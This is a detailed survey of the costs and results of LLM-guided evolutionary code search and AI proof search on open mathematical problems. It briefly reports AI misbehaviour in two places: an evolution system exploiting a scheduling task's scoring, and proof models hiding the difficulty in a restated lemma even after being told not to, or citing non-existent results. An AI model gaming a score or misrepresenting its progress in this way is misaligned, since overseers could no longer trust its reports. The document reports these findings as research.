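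This shows that archives, islands and similar parts often add little to plain hill-climbing. It doesn't show that selection by score is unnecessary, because the reference method also selects by score and Gupta and colleagues did not include independent sampling. Some of the remaining gains over hill-climbing came from choosing among rules during the search. Gupta and colleagues simulated a policy that starts 12 runs with different rules, then keeps the best five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. It uses as many calls as five complete runs and averaged 85.75 percent, against 84.35 percent for five runs of hill-climbing.

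### Where evolution has a clear lead

In other studies, evolution beats independent sampling by a wide margin or pulls ahead as the budget grows. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a search in which GPT-5 proposes ways to improve the training of a small language model. The search and best-of-N did about equally well on the first 80 samples, when the search had no earlier results to use, but the search was ahead at 160 and 240. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. With 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method, prompting alone gained little after the first few samples, while evolution kept improving. Both studies matched the number of programs rather than the number of tokens, so they probably overstate evolution's advantage.

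Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reported costs in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*. They compared best-of-N with their system, Mind Evolution, which evolves written answers instead of programs. The comparison covered planning tasks and a task that requires hiding a message in a piece of writing. Both methods used Gemini 1.5 Flash and could try up to 800 answers per problem.

| Task | Solved by best-of-N | Solved by Mind Evolution | Cost per problem, best-of-N | Cost per problem, Mind Evolution |
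|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 55.6% | 95.6% | $0.47 | $0.29 |
| Trip planning | 77.2% | 96.2% | $0.10 | $0.17 |
| Meeting planning | 69.4% | 85.0% | $0.39 | $0.52 |
| Hidden message | 1.0% | 46.5% | $0.19 | $0.33 |

On TravelPlanner, evolution solved more problems than plain sampling for less money. On the other three tasks it cost more per problem, so the extra spending may explain part of its lead, though it hardly explains the gap on the hidden-message task.

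Lee and colleagues also tested Mind Evolution without the model's criticism of earlier answers, the task-specific instructions and the evaluator's written comments. This version solved 46.1 percent of the TravelPlanner problems, fewer than best-of-N. Adding the criticism and instructions raised this to 76.1 percent, and adding the comments raised it to 91.1 percent. The problem statements leave out some of the rules, for example that a trip must end where it began. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learns these from the evaluator's comments, which it never sees in best-of-N. In the circle-packing prompt that Gideoni, Risi and Gal used, the model gets the evaluator's checking code from the start, so independent sampling doesn't have that disadvantage.

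## Stronger models and the number of candidates needed

Changing the model changed the outcome of several comparisons in the previous section. Other experiments vary the model deliberately, which shows how many candidates a better one saves. A model can improve sample efficiency (reaching a result with fewer candidates) but worsen compute efficiency, because each call takes more computation.

### DeepMind's tests of small and large models

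In AlphaEvolve's white paper, Novikov and colleagues write that FunSearch had "no benefit from larger" models, while AlphaEvolve benefits from the best ones available. The published evidence on FunSearch is the comparison by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, in which Codey found the full admissible set I(15,10) in two of five runs and StarCoder found it in none. If the models were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would still be Codey's about one time in five. The team claims that the choice of model matters little as long as the model has trained on enough code. Both models were small and trained for code, so the experiment couldn't show what a much larger general model would add. FunSearch's short functions and sparse prompts probably also give a better model little to work with.

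AlphaEvolve's ablation on matrix multiplication replaced the mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro with a single small model, and the results were clearly worse. The change removed both the stronger model and the mixing of models, which the developers value for producing varied proposals, so the ablation can't show how much each contributed. If the equal compute budgets include the compute used to run the models, the small model could make more calls and still did worse, which would be evidence that the mixture also uses compute more efficiently.

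### A cheap model on an easy problem and a hard one

Georgiev and colleagues measured how the number of calls needed depends on the quality of the model. They ran AlphaEvolve on the first autocorrelation inequality 50 times with a cheap model and 20 times with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, and they report that this ratio tends to be larger on harder problems.

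These figures can be used in the earlier break-even rule, which says that the stronger model costs less overall once one evaluation costs more than $(b - ra)/(r-1)$. Here $a$ and $b$ are the prices of a cheap and an expensive call, and $r$ is the number of cheap calls that replace one expensive call. If the two models use equal numbers of tokens, $b$ is between $15a$ and $30a$. The table gives the break-even cost of one evaluation, as a multiple of $a$, for the reported $r$ of 2 and for larger values that a harder problem might have.

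| Cheap calls per expensive call ($r$) | Break-even if an expensive call costs 15 times as much | Break-even if it costs 30 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 28 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a cheap call costs 0.1 cents, roughly the price of X-evolve's calls, and a processor core costs 4 cents an hour, as assumed earlier. An evaluation of 100 seconds then costs about as much as one cheap call, and an evaluation of 1,000 seconds as much as 11. If the cheap model needs twice as many candidates as the expensive one, it costs less in both cases. If it needs five times as many, the expensive model costs less with the longer evaluation, and at ten times as many, the expensive model may cost less even with the shorter one.

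Georgiev and colleagues found that running the cheapest model many times was the least expensive way to beat the published bound on this problem, at a few dollars in model calls. At the prices above, $3 buys 3,000 calls. Evaluating 3,000 programs for 100 seconds each takes 83 core-hours, which costs another $3.30, so evaluation could have doubled the total cost.

Running the cheap model on more threads would save time but raise its cost further. In the team's tests with 2 to 20 threads, doubling the threads roughly doubled the rate of calls but cut the time to a good result by less than half. Getting the cheap model to finish as quickly as the expensive one therefore means paying for more than twice as many calls.

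A harder problem is to make a Nikodym set as small as possible. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions, so the experiment gives no value of $r$ for them.

A hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results on a two-dimensional version of this problem, with $q$ values per coordinate, where $q$ is the square of a prime. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that leave out on the order of $q \log q$ of the $q^2$ points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it, without suggesting a method, that a set leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible. It quickly found sets of that order and later matched the known size. For $q = 101^2$, the two expressions are about 94,000 and 1.03 million points, ignoring constant factors.

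Georgiev and colleagues also saw runs with only high-end models do worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. They suggest that a weaker model has worse ideas on average but different ones. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. A language model changed a program 300 times in a row in each of 150 separate chains. Of these chains, 71 percent produced fewer than 100 different programs, and 87 percent produced fewer than 20 different program structures. A traditional random method of changing programs repeated itself far less often.

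The formula for independent tries counts every repeated program as a new try. If 300 calls produce only 100 different programs, a weak model given $r$ times as many calls gets far fewer than $r$ times as many chances to succeed. Calling a different model may then help more than calling the same one again.

### Five open models at equal calls and equal computation

Georgiev and colleagues compared their two models by price and number of calls. Xing and colleagues compared models by the computation each used. They tested Qwen3 with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks were circle packing, Heilbronn triangles, and placing 16 points so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the largest. A score of 1 equals the best published result.

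The two smallest models had up to 128 calls per run and the others up to 512. For each budget, Xing and colleagues tried many ways to divide the calls, from a single round of independent samples to a chain in which each call improves on the best program so far. They ran every setting ten times.

Larger models generally scored higher with the same number of calls, but most of their lead disappeared at equal computation. The curves for the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters nearly coincide on the distance problem, as do those for the 8 and 14 billion models on circle packing. The smallest Qwen model and Llama fall below the others.

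If two models reach equal scores with equal computation, the break-even rule favours the larger one. A call to the 14-billion-parameter model takes 1.75 times the computation of a call to the 8-billion-parameter model, so $b = 1.75a$. Equal scores at equal computation mean that $r$ is also 1.75. The numerator $b - ra$ is then zero, so the larger model takes less total computation whenever evaluation takes any.

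The next table shows the average score of best-of-N sampling and then the average with the best division of the calls.

| Model | Calls | Circle packing | Distance problem | Heilbronn triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 128 | 0.582 → 0.615 | 0.716 → 0.748 | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 128 | 0.738 → 0.790 | 0.694 → 0.906 | – |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 512 | 0.989 → 0.999 | 0.944 → 0.960 | 0.339 → 0.672 |
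| Qwen3, 14 billion | 512 | 0.926 → 0.980 | 0.867 → 0.981 | – |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 512 | 0.843 → 0.843 | 0.673 → 0.843 | 0.047 → 0.253 |

The second number is always at least as high as the first because the best division was chosen after seeing the results, so Xing and colleagues used a test that accounts for this. Four of the twelve gains were significant under this test at the 5 percent level, namely both gains on the Heilbronn triangles and those of the 4-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models on the distance problem. Refinement helped a capable model that still had room to improve, but it added little for the smallest model or on problems where plain sampling already came close to the record.

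Larger models in the table did not always do better. The 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter model in best-of-N on both problems where both were tested, and it still did worse on circle packing after refinement. Llama did much worse than the Qwen model with the same number of parameters, so size alone is a poor measure of a model's usefulness in a search.

### Different results from identical runs

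Ten runs with identical settings can differ more from one another than runs with two different models. To find out why some of their 512-step runs got stuck, Xing and colleagues read the programs that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote. On circle packing, high scores came from programs that use the optimisation library `scipy`. In one run, the model wrote such a program at call 13. In another, it arranged the circles in hand-built rows for 437 calls and the score reached 0.82, then jumped to 0.98 when the model used the library.

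Programs that used `scipy` scored 0.14 lower than the rest on the distance problem. Three runs produced a few lines of code that put 5 points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one, which scores 0.960. Six runs used numerical optimisers and ended between 0.58 and 0.95. One of these reached 0.67 by call 8 and did not improve in the remaining 504 calls. On circle packing, programs that used `scipy` scored 0.35 higher than the rest, so a model that always favoured the library would do well on that task and badly on the distance problem.

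Such variation makes it hard to measure how many calls a better model saves. If the number of calls before a success varies as much as it would for independent tries, its standard deviation is about equal to its mean. Georgiev and colleagues' 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one would then put the true ratio of calls between about 1.2 and 3.4, and a single run of each model would give almost no information about it.

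Variation also makes it worthwhile to move calls between runs. Xing and colleagues built BaSE, which starts ten runs and uses a bandit rule to decide which gets the next call. The model, prompt and total number of calls stay the same. They report an average score 12.3 percent higher than the strongest island-based system's across eight combinations of model and task.

That figure takes the best of three bandit rules separately for each combination. Thompson sampling, which gives calls to runs in proportion to their estimated chance of being the best, did best overall, and I calculate a gain of 10.9 percent for it from the published averages. The gain over the simple search that always builds on the best program is 8.4 percent. About 2 points of this come from dividing the calls among ten runs at random, and the rest from directing more calls to the promising runs. The largest gains, on the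 Heilbronn triangles, also have large uncertainties. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.874 with Thompson sampling (standard error 0.174) and 0.738 with ShinkaEvolve.

### Models from 2026 in the same search

*Frontier-Eng* (2026) tested nine newer models in OpenEvolve, with 100 iterations on each of 47 engineering tasks, such as speeding up encryption code or reducing the weight of a truss. The tasks are scored in different units, so the study ranked the models from 1 to 9 on each task and averaged the ranks. GPT-5.4 came first with an average rank of 3.54, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63, GLM-5 with 4.34 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 4.76. GPT-5.4 had the best score on 24 tasks and the worst on eight.

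In its original run, however, GPT-5.4 had an average rank of 5.68. The ranking uses a second run for GPT-5.4 but the original runs for the other models. Luck alone can hardly explain the change, because even if the ranks on each task were random, the difference between two averages over 47 tasks would have a standard deviation of only about 0.5. Something else probably changed between the runs, and nobody knows whether a second run would have helped the other models.

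The same study compared Claude Opus 4.6 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, under three search systems. Opus won 30 tasks to 13 with OpenEvolve, 29 to 13 with ShinkaEvolve, and 26 to 20 with AB-MCTS, which searches a tree of earlier attempts. With OpenEvolve, Opus improved on the starting program by a median of 73 percent, compared with 59 percent for gpt-oss-120b.

The team also ran gpt-oss-120b for 500 iterations on all 47 tasks. The chance of an improvement at iteration $t$ fell roughly as $1/t$, and the size of the $k$-th improvement fell as $1/k$. The median task had seven improvements. At these rates, about five of the seven come in the first 100 iterations, and the other 400 iterations add around 14 percent to the gain from the first 100. Running five times as many iterations would then make up a little over half of Opus's lead. That estimate is probably optimistic, because in the 100-iteration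 runs gpt-oss-120b typically made 99 percent of its gain in the first 25.

Dividing the calls among many separate runs didn't help gpt-oss-120b either. On ten tasks with 256 iterations in total, a single long run did best, and 16 runs of 16 iterations reached 91 percent of the best score. This is consistent with the gains from BaSE, which drops weak runs early and gives most of the calls to a few promising ones.

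*MadEvolve* (2026), which tested models on algorithms for cosmology, found that changes by large models improved the program 27.9 percent of the time, barely more than the 26.3 percent for lightweight models. At these rates, lightweight models would need about 1.06 times as many calls to produce the same number of improvements. If, for illustration, a large model costs ten times as much per call, it costs less overall only when each evaluation costs at least as much as about 150 lightweight calls. However, a large model wrote the best algorithm in all four applications, so the improvement rate may not reflect the rare, large improvements that decide the final result.

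The other study, also called *MadEvolve* (2026), applied the method to trading strategies. The table combines five runs. I calculated its last column from how many of each run's 20 best programs came from each model.

| Model | Programs written | Share that improved on the parent | Top-20 programs per 1,000 written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,061 | 40.2% | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 297 | 33.0% | 37 |
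| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,084 | 30.9% | 37 |
| o4-mini | 1,055 | 12.6% | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,062 | 8.2% | 10 |

The study classes Gemini 3 Flash as an efficient model and GPT-5.2 as a frontier model, but Gemini 3 Flash produced top programs about 3.5 times as often as GPT-5.2, and as often as Claude Opus 4.6. The models' prices don't predict this result, which is an argument for bandit rules that shift calls towards whichever model is doing well. The models in each run build on one another's programs, so these rates don't show how well a search using only one of them would do.

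*Evo-Bench* (2026), which includes the newest models in these studies, tested how well nine models could improve an agent's harness, the code that connects a language model to its tools, over at most 20 iterations. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 46.3 and 45.8. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K2.7-Code used all 20 iterations. Most runs of the other models ended early because of invalid code or because they stopped making progress. The gains rose roughly with the logarithm of the money spent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro achieved a useful improvement for less than a dollar.

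### Fewer candidates, but not always less computation

There is fairly strong evidence that better models are more sample-efficient, usually reaching a given score in fewer calls. Opus's lead over gpt-oss-120b held under three different search systems. The reduction in calls ranges from about 6 percent per improvement in cosmology to a factor of 2 on the autocorrelation inequality, and is probably larger on harder problems. Frontier models don't always need fewer calls, as GPT-5.2's results in trading show.

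The evidence on compute efficiency is mixed and mostly incomplete. Among the capable Qwen models, a larger model used about as much computation as a smaller one to reach the same score, excluding evaluation. On the autocorrelation inequality, the cheap commercial model had a large advantage on price. *Frontier-Eng* and the two MadEvolve studies compare models by number of iterations or programs, so they don't show which model reaches a result with the least computation. As evaluations become more expensive, the ranking by total cost approaches the ranking by number of candidates, because evaluation eventually accounts for nearly all the spending.

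### Targets that extra calls may never reach

Both kinds of efficiency assume that the weaker model gets there eventually. To see how far that assumption can fail, take the formula that Xing and colleagues fitted to the gap between a run's score and the record. For a chain of $T$ single calls, it reduces to

$$1 - V = e^{\beta_0}\,T^{\,a},$$

where $V$ is the average score, and $\beta_0$ and $a$ are constants for each model and problem ($a$ here is an exponent, not a price). On circle packing, $a$ is −0.60 for the 8-billion model and −0.08 for the 1.7-billion model, so the gap shrinks far more slowly for the smaller one.

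According to the fitted constants, a chain would reach an average of 0.9 after about 44 calls with the 8-billion-parameter model and 51 with the 14-billion model. The 4-billion model would need about 12,000 calls, and the 1.7-billion model about 20 billion calls. The 4-billion model does half as much computation per call as the 8-billion model, but it would need more than 100 times as much in total. These are extrapolations from runs of at most 128 calls for the small models, and Xing and colleagues call the formula a descriptive summary rather than a predictive law, so the exact numbers mean little. The 0.9 target is still meaningful because hand-built rows of circles never scored above about 0.89 in their runs, so a model that rarely writes an optimiser will stay below 0.9 for a very long time.

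A larger search can sometimes make a small model perform about as well as a large one. *EvoFlux* (2026) evolves workflows in which an agent calls a series of tools. With an expanded search budget, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 3.94, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 3.85, although its results varied more. Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B also improved but reached only 2.45 and 2.15. The study concludes that search can repair a partly correct plan but doesn't supply structure that the model fails to propose.

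A model that fails at one sampling volume won't necessarily fail at every volume. Llama-3.1 scored zero on the Heilbronn triangles under OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve, finding no valid arrangement of points in ten runs of 512 calls each. But with OpenEvolve's prompt, it averaged 0.25 in the simple search that always builds on the best program, and 0.44 when Thompson sampling divided the calls among ten runs. The zeros therefore came from the combination of the model and the search rules. Still, 0.44 is far below the 0.87 that the Qwen model of the same size reached with the same method and number of calls.

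## Open mathematical problems attempted under fixed budgets

Reports on code evolution rarely count failed runs, and a run that misses a record may still have made progress toward it. Attempts to prove open conjectures are easier to judge when a program checks the proofs and someone fixes the problems and the budget in advance. Most announcements of AI results in mathematics don't meet these conditions. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not," and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes this as a reason for building its test.

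### A verdict without a score

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician writes a conjecture as code, and its proof is also code, which Lean's compiler checks step by step. The placeholder `sorry` marks a missing step, so a proof counts only when no `sorry` remains.

Checking a proof costs almost nothing. Meta's h1, a proof-writing system described below, allows 20 minutes to check a file, which costs about 1.3 cents at the invented price of 4 cents per core-hour. When checking costs this little, the earlier break-even rule implies that a strong model saves money only if its calls cost less in total than the cheap calls they replace.

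The verdict is also hard to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker that compiles each submission in isolation, requires the theorem to be identical to their own copy, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. This blocks the kind of exploit that AdaEvolve found in its scheduling task. The formal statement can still be wrong. When researchers at Meta ran h1 on conjectures that others had written in Lean, it disproved a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) add in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof doesn't show that the result is new.

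A Lean proof with one gap counts as a failure, just as an empty file does, so a search has no partial score to improve. But Lean lists the errors and the steps still to prove, and a model can prove one lemma, keep it and move on to the next. A long session can therefore build up progress that a series of fresh starts would lose.

In these experiments, an attempt is a session in which a model writes, compiles and rewrites a proof, often for many hours. One successful h1 attempt took 95 hours. The number of attempts leaves out most of this trial and error, so the experiments below limit spending instead.

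### Sixty-eight Erdős problems at $300 each

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects problems posed by Paul Erdős on a website. For FrontierMath Erdős, he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there, looking for the hardest and most interesting. He chose conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them.

Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it had a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers and could delegate work to other agents. *OEIS Open* (2026), a similar test on conjectures about integer sequences, had found that neither aid improved accuracy, but Adamczewski and Bloom kept both in case newer models could use them better.

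A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Astra disproved problem 74, on colouring infinite graphs, for $218, and proved problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, for $247.

Astra settled problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, always for less than $300. A model as good as Astra would very probably have settled both, but the other four models settled neither. If every conjecture were equally hard for Astra, two successes against none would be weak evidence of a difference between models, because two equally good models sharing two successes at random would both go to the same named model about a quarter of the time.

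Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that resolving a problem costs about $10,000, at $300 per attempt and a 3 percent success rate. That rate is based on only two successes, so the true rate for similar problems could be between about 0.4 and 10 percent, which puts the cost between $3,000 and $80,000.

The estimate also depends on a price correction. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test calculated its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only resolutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. If we count the money Astra actually used, the run cost about $37,000 and settled three conjectures, at about $12,000 each.

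Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $N$ in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{n-1}$, have this property. Erdős conjectured that $N$ must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra's disproof shows that for any fraction, however small, some such set has an $N$ below that fraction of $2^n$.

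### What further attempts added

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. These attempts don't count towards the benchmark score.

| Problem | Attempts that settled it | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

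Altogether, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures, and the attempts cost more than $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, so the later attempts, which raised the count from two to five, cost about $200,000. That is around $67,000 for each additional conjecture, more than six times the original estimate. Most of the money went to 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, none of which Astra settled.

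By the earlier formula for repeated tries, a conjecture that Astra can settle one time in three, as it did with problems 548 and 571, would still be open after three attempts about 30 percent of the time. Some of the 56 may therefore be settled with a few more attempts of the same kind. Others may have a success rate too low for any realistic number of attempts, and the 172 failures don't show which conjectures are in which group.

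Repeated successes on the same problem sometimes used different arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

### AlphaProof Nexus with and without its extra parts

Google DeepMind had tried a much larger set of Erdős problems a few months earlier. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, which comes in four versions. In the basic version, several agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately on the same theorem. Each one edits the proof, reads Lean's error messages, tries again, and leaves notes for its next session. The second version adds AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system trained to prove competition-level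 theorems in Lean, which the agents can call to fill individual gaps. The third instead adds an evolutionary search in the style of AlphaEvolve, and the full version has both.

Evolutionary search needs a graded score, but Lean's result is "inherently binary", as Tsoukalas and colleagues put it. They therefore had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. The search was more likely to start from highly rated proofs but sometimes explored others.

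These ratings seem to be a poor guide to how close a proof is to being finished. Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated unfinished proofs for a random sample of the problems the system failed to solve. Many had moved the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. Other proofs relied on "known results" that don't exist.

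The team ran the full version of the system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per statement. The system settled nine of them, or 2.5 percent, and the model calls cost "a few hundred dollars" per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

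Afterwards, the team ran all four versions on the nine statements that the full version had settled. The basic version also settled all nine, but cost more on the harder ones. This test favours the full version because it leaves out the 344 statements that the full version failed to settle, some of which the basic version might have settled. The basic version's success is therefore strong evidence that evolution and AlphaProof weren't necessary for these results, much as simple baselines often matched code evolution.

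On the easier problems, repeating the basic version was cheaper than using the full version. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) compared published results on five of the Erdős problems. Three attempts by the basic version succeeded 75.4 percent of the time and cost $191 on average when they did. The full version succeeded 76 percent of the time, at $317.

### One long attempt or several short ones

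Moalla and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built h1 to test whether a simple loop can replace such systems given enough money. The model edits a Lean file, receives Lean's response after every edit, and can search the library of known theorems. When the checker rejects a proof, another model call summarises what has worked and what has failed, and the session continues from the current file. The session ends when the checker accepts a proof or the money runs out.

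Using the same model as AlphaProof Nexus, h1 succeeded in 82.5 percent of single attempts on the five Erdős problems, at an average of $121 per success. When Moalla and colleagues also counted failed attempts, average spending was $138. Three shorter h1 attempts needed $202 to reach at least the same success rate. At larger budgets, however, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single attempt, so the best way to divide the money depends on the budget and the problem.

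A longer attempt has an advantage because the model keeps its proved lemmas and its record of failed approaches. Longer attempts differ in this from the evolutionary runs that got stuck on a single poor idea, perhaps because a proof can keep growing while the approach to the unproved part changes. The evidence comes from only five problems, all of which AlphaProof Nexus had already solved. On a sixth, Erdős problem 125, the full version of AlphaProof Nexus succeeded, while Lean timed out in all sixteen h1 attempts.

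On the six problems, with a limit of $150 per attempt, one attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts describe the tools and the rules for disproofs and instruct the model not to give up just because a problem is open, but they give no advice on how to prove anything.

More reasoning before each step also saved money. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of 100 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition at low reasoning effort and 99 at high effort. The average cost per solved problem fell from $20.63 to $5.34 because the model needed far fewer attempts to get a proof to compile.

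Moalla and colleagues also varied the model within h1, on 100 conjectures that already have proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

- DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, proved 64 at about $4.89 per problem.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 66 with a limit of $25 per problem and 73 with a limit of $150.
- GPT-5.6 Sol passed 66 with a limit below $9 and eventually proved 78.

Sol's output tokens cost two and a half times as much as Gemini's, but Sol needed only about a third of the budget to prove the same number of conjectures. DeepSeek's output tokens cost about a hundredth as much as Sol's, which made DeepSeek very competitive on the easier conjectures, but the more expensive models did better on the hardest ones.

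The ranking of models depends on the loop that calls them. In AxProverBase, a simple loop that makes the model rewrite its whole proof after each round of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 of the 100 Putnam problems for up to $20 each, fewer than Claude Opus 4.5. In h1, it solved 69 with the same limit and overtook Opus. Comparing models in a loop that wastes their calls could therefore lead to choosing the wrong one.

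### Costs that leave out the failures

When the developers of a proof system give a price per problem, it is often the average cost of the successful attempts. This average leaves out the money spent on problems the system failed to solve.

The expected cost that Erol and colleagues define, the average cost of an attempt divided by its success rate $p$, does include the failures. If a successful attempt costs $C_s$ on average and a failed one costs $C_f$, it comes to

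$$C_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,C_f.$$

The total cost per success is the average cost of a successful attempt plus the cost of the failed attempts for each success. Failures add little when nearly every attempt succeeds but make up most of the total when successes are rare. In the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Astra's two successes cost $233 on average, and there were 33 failures for each success. At $300 per failure, the total cost per success is $233 + 33 × $300, or about $10,100.

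| Search | Average cost of a successful attempt | Total spending per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| h1 on five Erdős problems | $121 | $167 |
| Astra, benchmark run | $233 | about $10,100 |
| Astra, all attempts | $326 | about $15,700 |

A new result cost more than the last row shows, because several of the 14 successes were repeats. Astra's successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2 percent of the $220,000.

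Conditional cost can also make a better system look worse, because a system that gives up on hard problems keeps its average low. On a set of 23 graduate-level theorems, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol proved 11 within four hours, at an average of $8.97 each. With no time limit, it proved 14, at an average of $26.38. If the first 11 cost the same in both cases, the extra three cost about $90 each.

Moalla and colleagues report conditional cost in some comparisons because AlphaProof Nexus does, but they point out that it leaves out searches that never find a proof. It is undefined for a problem that a system never solves, so they dropped problem 125 from the five-problem comparison. The figure of "a few hundred dollars" per problem for AlphaProof Nexus may also leave out failed searches, in which case the true cost per success is much higher. Even if each of the 353 searches cost $300, the nine successes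 would cost almost $12,000 each.

The last few problems in a benchmark can cost nearly as much as all the others together. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems for about $6,200. The last two took eight more attempts each, at an estimated combined cost of $5,800 even if each set of attempts stopped at the first success. One of the two had also become easier to solve after its statement was corrected.

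### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI announced several of the most prominent mathematical results of 2026, but its disclosures vary from one result to the next. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that in February the company ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) puts the number judged correct at about five. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, these attempts involved human prompting that broke the rules, although OpenAI later replaced it with a simple prompting strategy.

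On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions by an internal version of Astra to problems that had gone at least a decade without progress. OpenAI wrote that finding the solutions took tokens worth "roughly $2,000" at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, read it as the price of each. Either way, the figure covers only problems that were solved. The post calls the ten results a selection and doesn't say how many problems were tried, which Willison also noticed. The $2,000 also excludes the later work of preparing the manuscripts, which people did using the model.

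In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Liu notes that it covers a version with an external force, not the famous prize problem. According to OpenAI's account, cited by Moalla and colleagues, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. If every agent had worked throughout and cost $16 an hour, the average for Astra's successful Erdős attempts, the total would have been about $14 million. This is only a rough illustration, since many agents may have been idle and the model may have had a different price.

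The fullest disclosure came in October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, which cites OpenAI's repository. Most came from one fixed procedure, with exceptions including the work on the Riemann zeta function. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive product tier.

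Engadget reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, although its advisory group of mathematicians had asked companies to publish prompts and compute costs. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

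The three-hour figure seems to cover only the published results, and failed problems may well have taken longer. At three hours for each of the 4,000 problems, the evaluation would have used 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each of the 372 groups. The success rate is also uncertain. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 percent, but one group can contain answers to several problems, and OpenAI published only what it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some results may also be wrong. Liu writes that about half were unverified at release, and that within days three manuscripts had been withdrawn and fourteen revised.

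### Who chose the problems

| Search | Who chose the problems | Problems tried | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, First Proof | eleven outside mathematicians, from their own research | 10 | about 5 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements | volunteers who had written them in Lean | 353 | 9 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, integer sequences | Google DeepMind | 492 | 44 |
| OpenAI, ten advances | OpenAI | not disclosed | 10 |
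| FrontierMath Erdős, benchmark run | Bloom | 68 | 2 |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | Meta's team, from a public collection | 236 | 8 |
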